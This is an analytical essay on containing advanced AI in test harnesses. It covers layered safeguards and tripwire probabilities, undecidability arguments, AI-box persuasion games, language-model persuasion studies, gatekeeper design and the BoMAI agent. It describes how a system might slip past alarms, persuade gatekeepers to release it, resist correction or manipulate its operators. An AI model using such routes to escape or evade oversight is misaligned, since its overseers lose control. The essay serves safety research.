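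Vermeer and Heitzenrater organize safeguards into four components that security engineers already use. *Primitives* are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics. *Protocols* define how the primitives work together. *Practices* add the real-world constraints that keep the protocols usable. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker can do. For the one-time pad, the cipher is the primitive, and the protocol covers how two people share the key and cross off the parts they have used. One practice might be to keep the key in a safe that nobody may open alone. The threat model might be an attacker who can intercept every message but cannot get into the room with the safe. The arrangement is secure only against an attacker who fits the threat model, so a claim that it is secure means little without one.

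The paper illustrates the method with two people, Alice and Bob, whose messages an AI called AIvan is trying to read. Each time they assume that AIvan is more capable, they add another defense. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals, and switch to ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. If they assume AIvan can invent new physics, they fall back on the one-time pad. The paper also treats people as a possible weak point, but argues that attempts to persuade them might fail and that an action can require several people's approval.

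The layers are meant to delay AIvan and expose its attack, not to make Alice and Bob invulnerable. Suppose that a system must take ten steps to get out, and that each step independently has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance that at least one alarm goes off is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the system can choose steps that each have only a 2% chance, the figure drops to about 18%. Extra layers are therefore most useful when the system cannot tell which steps are least likely to set off an alarm, which is one reason for requiring that it be unable to study its tripwires.

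The two researchers call their central claim a hypothesis, and RAND has not settled the matter. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, which describes the wider research program, asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system. The report also aims to protect American infrastructure from attacks by a superintelligence, wherever they come from, which is a different problem from containing one in a test harness. Its reasoning may apply better to a harness, because the people who run one, unlike those who defend a power grid, know where the system is, choose the hardware around it and can stop the test. In another RAND paper from November 2025, Vermeer examined technical options for countering a rogue AI that had already spread around the world and concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable. That makes it more important to stop such a system before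 it gets out.

### When a limit holds and the device does not

A published reply to the RAND report welcomes the attempt but objects that many of the proposed safeguards already fail against human attackers, who have got past air gaps and get around cryptography by manipulating the people who use it. The reply argues that if humans can defeat a safeguard, nobody should expect it to stop a superintelligence by default. It also points out that the repeated, thorough security evaluations the report calls for could take years, and AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time.

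Existing failures are a valid objection to devices and the people who run them, but not to the limits themselves. For example, Soviet agencies used one-time pads in the 1940s. Under wartime pressure, the organization that produced the pads printed some pages twice, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages. The mathematical guarantee of secrecy still held for any key that nobody reused, but the printers had broken that condition without telling the people who relied on it.

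Every safeguard of this kind depends on conditions that engineers and staff must meet. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a research nonprofit that hopes to invent safety mechanisms comparable to cryptographic primitives. It plans to study whether the mechanisms' guarantees still hold when people combine them into larger systems that include AI models, tools and institutions.

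Past failures do not prove, however, that no version of these safeguards could work. People work around an air gap in a factory because they need to move data in and out every day, but a laboratory can ban such transfers for a week-long test. We also can't calculate a success rate from published failures, because few people hear about the attacks that air gaps stop.

The objection about time is stronger against RAND's original proposal than against a harness. To protect a country's infrastructure, thousands of organizations would have to replace equipment and retrain staff, whereas a developer could start with one building. But even one building needs software that independent experts have had years to attack and repair, as Babcock and colleagues insisted. Experts cannot do that work in the weeks after a new model turns out to be more capable than expected. Delay is also useful only if the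 operators act before it ends. A barrier that delays a system for an hour helps if an alarm cuts the power within a minute, but not if the alarm goes to a committee that meets once a week.

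## The proof that no general test for safe programs exists

The operators of a test harness must eventually decide whether to let the system out. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues argue from the theory of computation that no general procedure can make this decision correctly. Despite the title, in the 2021 version they assume a perfect box, in which experts can test a superintelligence without anyone coming to harm, and ask whether the experts could verify that it would be harmless outside.

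### The halting problem

The proof relies on a much older result about whether programs stop. A program that adds up a shop's receipts stops after the last receipt, and anyone who reads the code can see that it will. Other programs are harder to judge. For example, a beginner could write a ten-line program that searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops when it finds them. Pierre de Fermat asserted in the 1630s that no such numbers exist, which would mean that the program runs forever, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that he was right.

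The halting problem asks for a procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether the program would eventually stop. Simply running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year may stop tomorrow. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. To see why, suppose that somebody has written one and called it Halts. They could then use it to write another program:

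```
Contrary(P):
    if Halts(P, P): loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

Contrary takes the text of a program P, uses Halts to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When Contrary is run on its own text, it runs forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so a Halts that is always right cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare Halts to a library catalog that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalog fails once an author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what the entry predicts.

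### From halting to harm

Alfonseca told Pearson (2016), a journalist at Motherboard, that the paper uses the standard method of reducing one problem to another, then applying what is known about one to the other. Suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) always decides correctly, in finite time, whether running program R on data D would harm humans. Suppose also that "harm" has a precise definition, so that the proof does not depend on the word being vague.

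Now take any Turing machine T and any input I. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. It can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, but it only reads and writes symbols on a tape, so running it harms nobody. Put T inside a larger program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

The last line stands for any fixed action that harms people and takes a finite time. If T stops on I, the program goes on to that line. If T runs forever, the program never gets there. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, and anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem in one line:

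```
Halts(T, I):
    return Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))
```

Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist. The argument does not require anyone to run HaltHarm, only to apply Harm to it.

Alfonseca and colleagues use an unusual definition of containment. They call a superintelligent machine *containable* if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy would need Harm, so they conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every case of it. In the first version of their paper, from 2016, they claimed that containment was impossible in principle, but they later narrowed this to "total containment". Even the narrower phrase may mislead, because their definition requires the strategy to let a harmless program act,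 whereas most people would say that a locked box contains a harmless program too.

### Rice's theorem

As CSER points out in its reply, the core of the argument comes from a theorem the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any such property that some programs have and others do not. One example, from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), is whether a program adds 1 to whatever number it receives. No algorithm can correctly sort all programs into those that do and those that don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is less than 100 lines long, which an algorithm can easily check.

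The theorem limits what developers can promise. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies it to automated content moderation, code review and the verification of "aligned" AI, where guarantees "can never be total". But an incomplete check may still be useful. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen used similar reasoning to prove that no program can detect every computer virus without ever flagging a harmless program, yet people still use antivirus software.

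Alfonseca and colleagues also argue from Rice's theorem that, because "displays superintelligence" is a non-trivial property, we may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. But a property that no algorithm can decide for every program can still be easy to recognize in a particular one. For example, no algorithm can decide in general which programs play legal chess, but people could easily tell that Deep Blue did.

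Rice's theorem may not apply to containment, because it covers only properties that depend on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) describes a program that writes a secret in its memory, erases it, and then behaves exactly like a harmless program. The two programs give the same outputs, but anyone watching the first program's memory learns the secret. Containment in the sense of Lampson's confinement problem therefore depends on how a program computes as well as on what it outputs. Fox says the same about intelligence, since we would hardly call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question.

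Fox concludes that whether a general test for contained programs exists is still an open question, but expects that none does. The objection is sound against the argument from Rice's theorem but weaker against the direct argument from halting. The halting argument works against any test that must detect a harmful final action, provided that running T leaks nothing before that action. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that nothing leaks, since they treat a Turing machine as isolated from the world.

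### One procedure for all programs, or a proof about one

CSER replies that a developer does not need a procedure that works for all programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then halts is entirely predictable, despite Rice's theorem. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a closer example because it settled whether a particular program would ever halt.

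The paper illustrates the difficulty of the problem with busy beavers, and later work on them has become evidence for CSER. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that, among all those with the same number of internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that the answer was unknown even for machines with five states. The best candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining machines with a computer-checked proof and confirmed that the candidate was the busy beaver. The collaborators had to invent several methods, which fits the theorem, because a finite set of programs may be decidable, but the methods have to keep getting more complex as the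 programs grow.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the distinction between one program and all programs. They also assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that its possible inputs include everything such a simulation could run. A single program of this kind may be as hard to predict as all programs together. The Python interpreter, for instance, is one program, but a procedure that could predict what it will do with any input would have to predict every Python program. Alfonseca and colleagues think that this generality is unavoidable if superintelligent machines are to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

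CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so engineers could in principle build even a superhuman system that does not run arbitrary code. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing which programs to carry out. The comparison with people is reasonable, but the engineering proposal would make language models much less useful, because they already write and run code as an ordinary part of their work.

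A developer may not need a general test for safe programs. The paper also assumes that the system's language includes an operation that harms humans, and a harness works by removing such operations. If an interpreter has no instruction for sending data over a network, no program it runs can use one. An engineer can confirm this by examining the interpreter, without predicting what any program will do.

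### What the theorem implies for a harness

A barrier can stop something without anyone predicting what it will do. A concrete barrier, for example, stops every car below a certain weight and speed, wherever the driver is going. Alfonseca and colleagues begin their proof by assuming a perfect box, so the proof cannot show that no such box exists.

Whether the software part of a wall works is a question about one program. In 2009, a team led by the computer scientist Gerwin Klein completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly, so it does not make a whole harness secure. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* quotes Klein's remark that nobody can verify the safety of a system that is meant to show truly unexpected behavior. That is a reason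 to verify the wall instead of the system behind it.

The theorem applies to the decision to release, but even there a checker may reject whatever it cannot verify. Harm must answer correctly about every program, while a cautious checker needs to be right only when it answers "safe" and can treat everything else as dangerous. Such a checker exists, because a program that rejects everything never calls a dangerous program safe. Many compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, similarly refuse a program if they cannot confirm that it handles its data consistently, even if it would have run correctly.

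Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems to pass such a check. Developers would start with a few components that they have proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all provably safe in the chosen sense. However, the checker would also reject some safe systems, and it might reject every system worth releasing. The theorem doesn't imply that it would, but Alfonseca and colleagues suspect so because engineers have used formal verification mainly for narrow tasks such as train scheduling.

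A time limit also gets around the proof. No method can decide in general whether T ever halts, but running T for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit. If a harness cuts the power after N steps, an isolated simulation of N steps shows whether HaltHarm would reach its harmful line before the cutoff. Melo and colleagues note that developers already limit how much text a language model may produce in one reply. They suggest a counter for the whole system, because an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run indefinitely.

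The time limit has two weaknesses. Each simulation covers only one input, and there may be too many inputs to check. The limit also restricts how long the program runs, but not what happens afterward. A program that sends instructions to a factory in its tenth step and then stops may cause harm a year later, and simulating the program would not show that harm. Predicting it would require predicting how the people and machines that receive the output will behave. A harness can prevent the harm by blocking the message, but once the operators pass the message on, they have to judge its effects in some other way.

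### Possible in principle, infeasible in practice

In practice, the more serious difficulty is the amount of work. A developer could in principle try every input on a program that always stops. But a message of 100 characters, each stored in 8 bits, has about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible versions, far more than the number of possible 128-bit keys, which is already too many to try. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but not necessarily practical to decide.

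Cleverer methods can examine many inputs at once, but they too may be slow. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results about the worst cases. One is that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so the work can grow exponentially with the network's size under all known methods. The worst case is harder still for transformers, the kind of network behind language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that deciding whether two transformers of a simplified type behave identically can take memory that grows exponentially with their size.

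These results describe the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Tools for verifying simpler networks, which researchers compare in a yearly competition, have improved substantially, but they still largely cannot verify transformers. Großmann agrees that restricted systems and narrow properties may be checkable, and objects only to the hope of a general guarantee across open-ended conditions.

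A system that rewrites itself presents a further problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle check a fixed, finite system. But if a system's changes can make a safe program unsafe, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether the next change will keep it safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe. A harness can avoid the problem by freezing the program during the test, or by halting it after each change until someone checks the new version. Either measure takes time, and neither can certify that the system will stay safe if it keeps changing after release.

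CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this "a great potential source of risk". Alfonseca and colleagues concede in turn that, in the best case, people would have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding which machines are harmful. People already live with a similar risk, since nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not start a chain of events leading to nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle whether a superintelligence could be safe in the same practical sense. A developer can also choose which errors to risk. A cautious checker errs by rejecting safe systems, which loses money but does not endanger lives.

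### Wider arguments for impossibility

Haider lists five obstacles to complete control of a superintelligence, one of which is the theorem just described. Another is the order "Disobey this order", which no machine can obey or disobey consistently. This shows that some orders make no sense, but it doesn't show that a machine given such an order could escape containment. Haider makes a more relevant point about ethics, which is that people disagree about what counts as harm and rules written in advance may not fit new situations. The halting argument avoids this difficulty by assuming a precise definition of harm, so a developer would still face it even if Harm could exist.

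The obstacle Haider calls incorrigibility, a system's tendency to resist correction, bears on Tyler's proposal to make a machine indifferent to being switched off. Haider describes work by Soares and colleagues showing that such a machine would not accept even a small loss to keep its off switch working. It might also build successors without one. This argument about the machine's goals strengthens the case for a harness but does not show that a harness would fail.

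Haider also uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system able to do arithmetic cannot prove the general claim that whatever it proves is true. This adds to the halting argument because it limits how far a machine can verify a successor that reasons in the same way or more powerfully. Haider goes too far in concluding that a system therefore cannot reliably prove its own safety. The theorem rules out a proof of the general claim, but a particular statement about the system's safety may still have a proof, and human examiners may use a different system of logic to find one.

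*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that the best we can hope for is "safer AI", which would never be completely safe. Yampolskiy grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully verifiable, but concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The paper's most distinctive argument is that people who keep control of an AI can give it foolish or malicious orders, but letting the AI decide means giving up control. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a highway. One that relies more on its own judgment would pull over first or look for a rest stop. A car with full control might drive to a gym without any order because it has concluded that the passenger needs exercise.

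That dilemma does not depend on computability, so better verification would not remove it. But it arises when people put a system to use, and a system under test does not have to drive anyone. Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, and says that computer scientists normally rule out impossibility before investing in a solution. But the lack of such a proof does not show that the problem is unsolvable. Yudkowsky, whom the paper quotes at length, pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single working method would refute it.

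## Whether human gatekeepers can be persuaded

Even if a harness is technically secure, someone has the power to let the AI out. Yudkowsky argued in the early 2000s that this person is the weakest part of any container, because a mind much better than ours could persuade them to release it. The usual reply was that a gatekeeper could keep saying no. Yudkowsky made a game out of this disagreement, the AI-box experiment, which became the best-known evidence in the dispute.

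### The AI-box experiment

According to Yudkowsky's page on the experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release the AI. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player agreed to pay $10 in the first run, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July, if the gatekeeper did not release the AI.

The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, nor does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint or an internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The AI player may lie freely within the game but may not offer or threaten anything outside it. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including being illogical and stepping out of character, but has to keep talking and may not consult friends or insist on a committee.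 Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the second run. The first two runs had only the minimum time and a secrecy rule.

Under the secrecy rule, the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. In a July 2002 mailing list message, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they will find it harder to assume that it could not happen to them.

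Yudkowsky's page lists only the first two games, and the gatekeeper released the AI in both. His essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* describes three more, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped playing. Gatekeepers therefore released the AI in three of the five games.

### Later games

The most active later player was Tuxedage, a LessWrong member who lost a game as the AI in January 2013 and won one later that year. Tuxedage reports in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that the gatekeeper in the winning game, SoundLogic, had never lost before and gave up $40 by releasing the AI. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to read and answer each message. Tuxedage then lost two games that carried a $750 prize, and later won another game. Tuxedage counts three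 wins and three losses overall, but one of those wins was as a gatekeeper, so Tuxedage was released in two of five games as the AI.

The gatekeepers in these games misjudged how easily they could be persuaded. SoundLogic had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1%, or 10% after hearing about earlier games. The two gatekeepers who won the $750 games had put it at 2% and at less than 1%, but both said afterward that they had come close to giving in. One of them, Alexei, concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how likely one is to be persuaded.

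Another gatekeeper describes a defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. This player had thought it impossible to lose to a person of roughly equal ability, but released the AI after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the two players lived together. In the comments, other people report winning easily as gatekeepers, and one offers to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that they would win in that role. At those odds, an AI player who could win more than one game in eleven would profit on average.

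Not every gatekeeper found the experience intense. The gatekeeper in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* won and thought the game uninteresting. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki page that mocks Yudkowsky, quotes Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who beat Yudkowsky. Wallace treated release as a serious question but was never "on the verge of doing it."

Nobody has a complete count of the games. In 2013, Tuxedage believed that Yudkowsky was the only other person who had ever won as the AI, out of a great many attempts, but then added a link to someone else's win.

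### What the games are evidence of

The games support the claim that a person using only text has sometimes talked a determined gatekeeper into releasing an imaginary AI. One genuine case is enough to establish this, even though there were few games and the players chose themselves. The games are very weak evidence of how often this happens. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, three releases in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. They were not a random sample, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who favored boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, though he later relaxed it for money. People may also be less likely to report a game in which the gatekeeper said no for two hours.

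Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't be sure that any gatekeeper was actually persuaded. A gatekeeper might have given in to draw attention to the dangers of AI, or agreed privately to report a release. A commenter on the four-hour game suggested that a trusted person could read the log and answer a few questions about it, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. Tuxedage did something similar, and other players who read the logs of two games confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This makes fraud less likely, but it doesn't show whether the same arguments would have worked on someone guarding a real machine. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

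People who find the games alarming argue that if an ordinary person can sometimes win in two hours, a superintelligence with more time, more knowledge and a better understanding of the gatekeeper should win far more often. The game also handicaps the AI player, since only a voluntary release counts as a win.

On the opposing interpretation, the games show only that one unaided person is a poor safeguard. In the forum arguments of 2009 and 2010, somebody stated the engineers' objection: "Programmers don't build their test harnesses out of human beings." The rules give one person sole power to release the system, require that person to talk to it, and forbid outside advice. A real gatekeeper could take more time to decide or ask colleagues. A gatekeeper in the game also risks only a few dollars and knows that nothing dangerous will get out, whereas a real one would have much stronger reasons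 to refuse. But a real one might also face stronger temptations, because a real AI could offer an actual cure for a sick child.

I think the games support a modest version of both interpretations. They are good evidence against relying on anyone's confidence that they can resist persuasion, but they provide almost no evidence about a well-designed organization. The engineers' objection does not eliminate the need for people, because someone still has to decide whether to release the system.

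### How persuasive language models are

In the AI-box games, a person had to play the AI. Researchers can now measure how well real AI systems persuade people, but they can't yet measure how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human persuaders who had money at stake. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment of this kind in which people took a quiz of trivia questions and forecasts while a persuader tried to steer their answers. Quiz takers earned a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders earned one when quiz takers chose the assigned answer, right or wrong. The models were more persuasive than the paid humans.

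*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared how persuasive models and people are, and found that the results varied widely, largely because of differences in context. A model's advantage in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

In the largest test so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

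| Persuader | Average shift toward the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours on average, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

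Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was giving them false information.

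This suggests that making the system write briefly and slowly would be a simple precaution for a harness. But this only reduced these models' persuasiveness to the level of expert humans, and human players have sometimes won the AI-box game. A superintelligence might also make better use of fifty words than today's models do.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

A gatekeeper is in a different position from someone in an opinion study. Most participants had no reason to defend their first answer and lost nothing by changing it. A shift of 13 points might take someone from 45 to 58 on whether a policy is a good idea. We can't infer from such a shift how often the same AI could persuade a gatekeeper to do something the gatekeeper knows is forbidden, expects to be punished for and has promised not to do.

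The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes a little closer to the gatekeeper's situation, because it measured an action. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. These are small sums, though, and giving to charity breaks no rule. The quiz is closer in another way, since participants had a financial reason to resist a persuader pushing a wrong answer. But they weren't sure of the answers to begin with, whereas a gatekeeper with a firm rule knows what to do.

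An average can also hide the people who are unusually easy to persuade. They matter most for security because a system that speaks to many gatekeepers can succeed if it finds one of them. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

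The gap between opinion and action matters less if the gatekeeper's job is to form an opinion. Under a rule such as "release the system when you judge it to be safe", a system can get out by changing the gatekeeper's judgment, without persuading anyone to break a rule as it would have to under "never connect this machine to a network". Test harnesses usually end in a judgment about whether the system is safe, so the opinion studies are more relevant to them than they first appear.

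At least one case has occurred outside the laboratory. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 forum post, recounts that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe the company's LaMDA model was "a sweet kid" while testing it. Lemoine made confidential information about the model public and invited a lawyer to represent it. The post treats this as an accident, because LaMDA probably had no plan to persuade anyone. Google fired Lemoine, who had broken the company's rules out of sincere belief but could not release the model.

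### Gatekeepers as an institution

The simplest institutional safeguard against persuasion is to require several people to approve the AI's release. Arenamontanus, a commenter on *The AI Box Experiment*, pointed out that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out that way, because they would have to convince a system of people and rules instead of one guard.

How much extra gatekeepers help depends on how the developer divides the power among them. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, and each decides independently.

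| Who can release the system | Chance of a wrongful release |
|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% |
| Any three of five, acting together | 0.9% |
| All five, acting together | 0.001% |

Adding people who can each release the AI therefore makes a harness weaker. The 2022 post similarly calls each additional person who reads a powerful system's output "an additional failure point". Requiring all five gatekeepers to agree makes the harness far stronger, but only if they, like the barriers in a harness, do not share a weakness. For example, one argument might persuade everyone with the same professional background.

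Developers can also rotate staff so that nobody talks to the system long enough to form an attachment or be worn down. This helps when release requires several people to agree, but when any one of them could release the system, rotation gives it more people to try to persuade.

A third safeguard, also among Byzantine Laser's layers of checks, is to ensure that no one who talks to the system can release it. Another commenter in the thread compared this to prison therapists, who spend hours with inmates but never have the keys. The separation has to be physical as well as official. Yudkowsky mentions in his rules that, with lax security, a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cell phone. The people who can release the system also need their own evidence. If they see only a report by an operator who has come to trust the system, the operator will argue for release on its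 behalf, perhaps more convincingly than a machine could.

Delay may be the most promising safeguard, and SoundLogic's game gives a small piece of evidence for it. After "a fair bit of thought", SoundLogic no longer endorsed the decision to release the AI. A compulsory wait of a few days might have reversed that decision before it took effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's persuasive effect on their participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. Their follow-up does not show how much of the effect fades in the first few days, and a delay gives little protection if the system can keep talking to the gatekeepers during it.

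An attempt at persuasion may also fail, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater argued in their work for RAND, and the failure may expose the system. Suppose a system approaches one gatekeeper after another, persuades each with a probability of 10%, and has a 50% chance of being reported each time it fails. Its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. If nobody ever reported it, it would almost certainly succeed eventually. A system that cares about its future might decide the risk is too great.

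The weakness in this argument is that gatekeepers can only report attempts they recognize. They would easily recognize a demand for release, but they might miss a series of friendly, useful and slightly misleading answers. Participants in the opinion studies were poor at noticing falsehoods. One possible remedy is to have the transcripts read by reviewers who take no part in the conversations, ideally with their identities hidden from the system.

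Most of these safeguards could be tested with people. Yudkowsky suggested committee versions of the game in 2002 but left others to run them. The 2022 post proposes a contest in which a team of persuasion experts plays the AI. A researcher earns points by getting correct answers to scientific questions from the team and loses many points if the AI escapes. The average score over many games would measure how well a set of safeguards balances safety against information. Such a contest would be better evidence than the original games, though humans would still play the AI.

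### An agent with nothing to gain from release

All of these safeguards are designed for a system that wants to get out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) instead describes an agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that would gain nothing by persuading its operator to open the door.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, and the operator is locked in with it. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

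The agent chooses its actions only to maximize the total reward it expects in the current episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after step 40. The agent keeps what it has earned but loses up to 60 points it could still have won. Whatever the operator does outside comes too late to affect that episode's rewards. The agent might manipulate the operator into giving it higher rewards, but it has no reason to send the operator out to do anything.

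The argument has a gap, because the agent must learn how its world works and could get it wrong. It might come to believe that its reward is the number that ends up in the computer's memory, instead of the number the operator typed. Both beliefs would fit everything the agent had observed, as long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory. If it held the first belief, it could see a benefit in persuading the operator to go out and start a process that would later alter the memory.

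Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favor models that need little memory during an episode. Because the room is sealed, an accurate model doesn't need to simulate the outside world until the door opens, but a model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events, which takes more memory. The agent multiplies each model's initial weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of units of memory the model needs during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a model that needs ten extra units has its initial weight cut by a further factor of 1,024.

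They call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onward, the agent always plans with a benign model. The result depends on several assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.
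- The true description of the world is among the models that the agent considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.

The assumption about memory is the most open to doubt. Cohen and colleagues support it by observing that successful game-playing programs tend to use more memory in larger environments, which is suggestive but far from proof. The assumption that the agent considers the true model also makes BoMAI impossible to build as described, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

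The guarantee is also only asymptotic, as the word "asymptotically" in the title indicates. The theorem guarantees good behavior from some episode onward but does not say which one. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), acknowledges that it can offer only informal arguments about what the agent does before then. A developer would therefore still need ordinary safeguards during the early episodes, when the agent's beliefs are least reliable.

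BoMAI also differs from ordinary containment because it depends on the agent's goals as well as on the room. The theorem covers an agent designed to maximize reward within an episode, so it gives no assurance about a system that has picked up a longer-term goal in training. Such a system might sacrifice 60 points to get its operator to leave the room.

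## Testing the system without letting it talk to its operators

Committees, staff rotation and waiting periods are all designed for a system that talks to somebody. In an early forum discussion of the AI-box experiment, one commenter suggested that testers "just make sure not to communicate with the AI." The commenter argued that testers could tell whether a system was intelligent without interviewing it, by looking at the original solutions it found inside an isolated world.

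The forum user tailcalled (2015), in *Boxing an AI?*, proposed that developers connect the system to an advanced computer game, reward it for playing well, and never tell it that anything exists outside the game. Tailcalled thought it "completely trivial" to stop a system from escaping if nobody helps it. In a follow-up, *The hardcore AI box experiment*, tailcalled concluded that Yudkowsky's games had exposed a weakness in people, not in boxes, and that developers can remove it by giving the system no chance to manipulate people.

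The argument is strongest when its premises are separate:

1. A system in a well-built harness cannot get out unless a person helps it.
2. Nobody will help it unless it has influenced them, and it cannot influence people it has no access to.
3. Developers can test a system without giving it that access.

If all three are true, developers can run a test that the system cannot escape. A stronger version of the argument adds that developers would then not need a box, because there would be nothing left for it to prevent.

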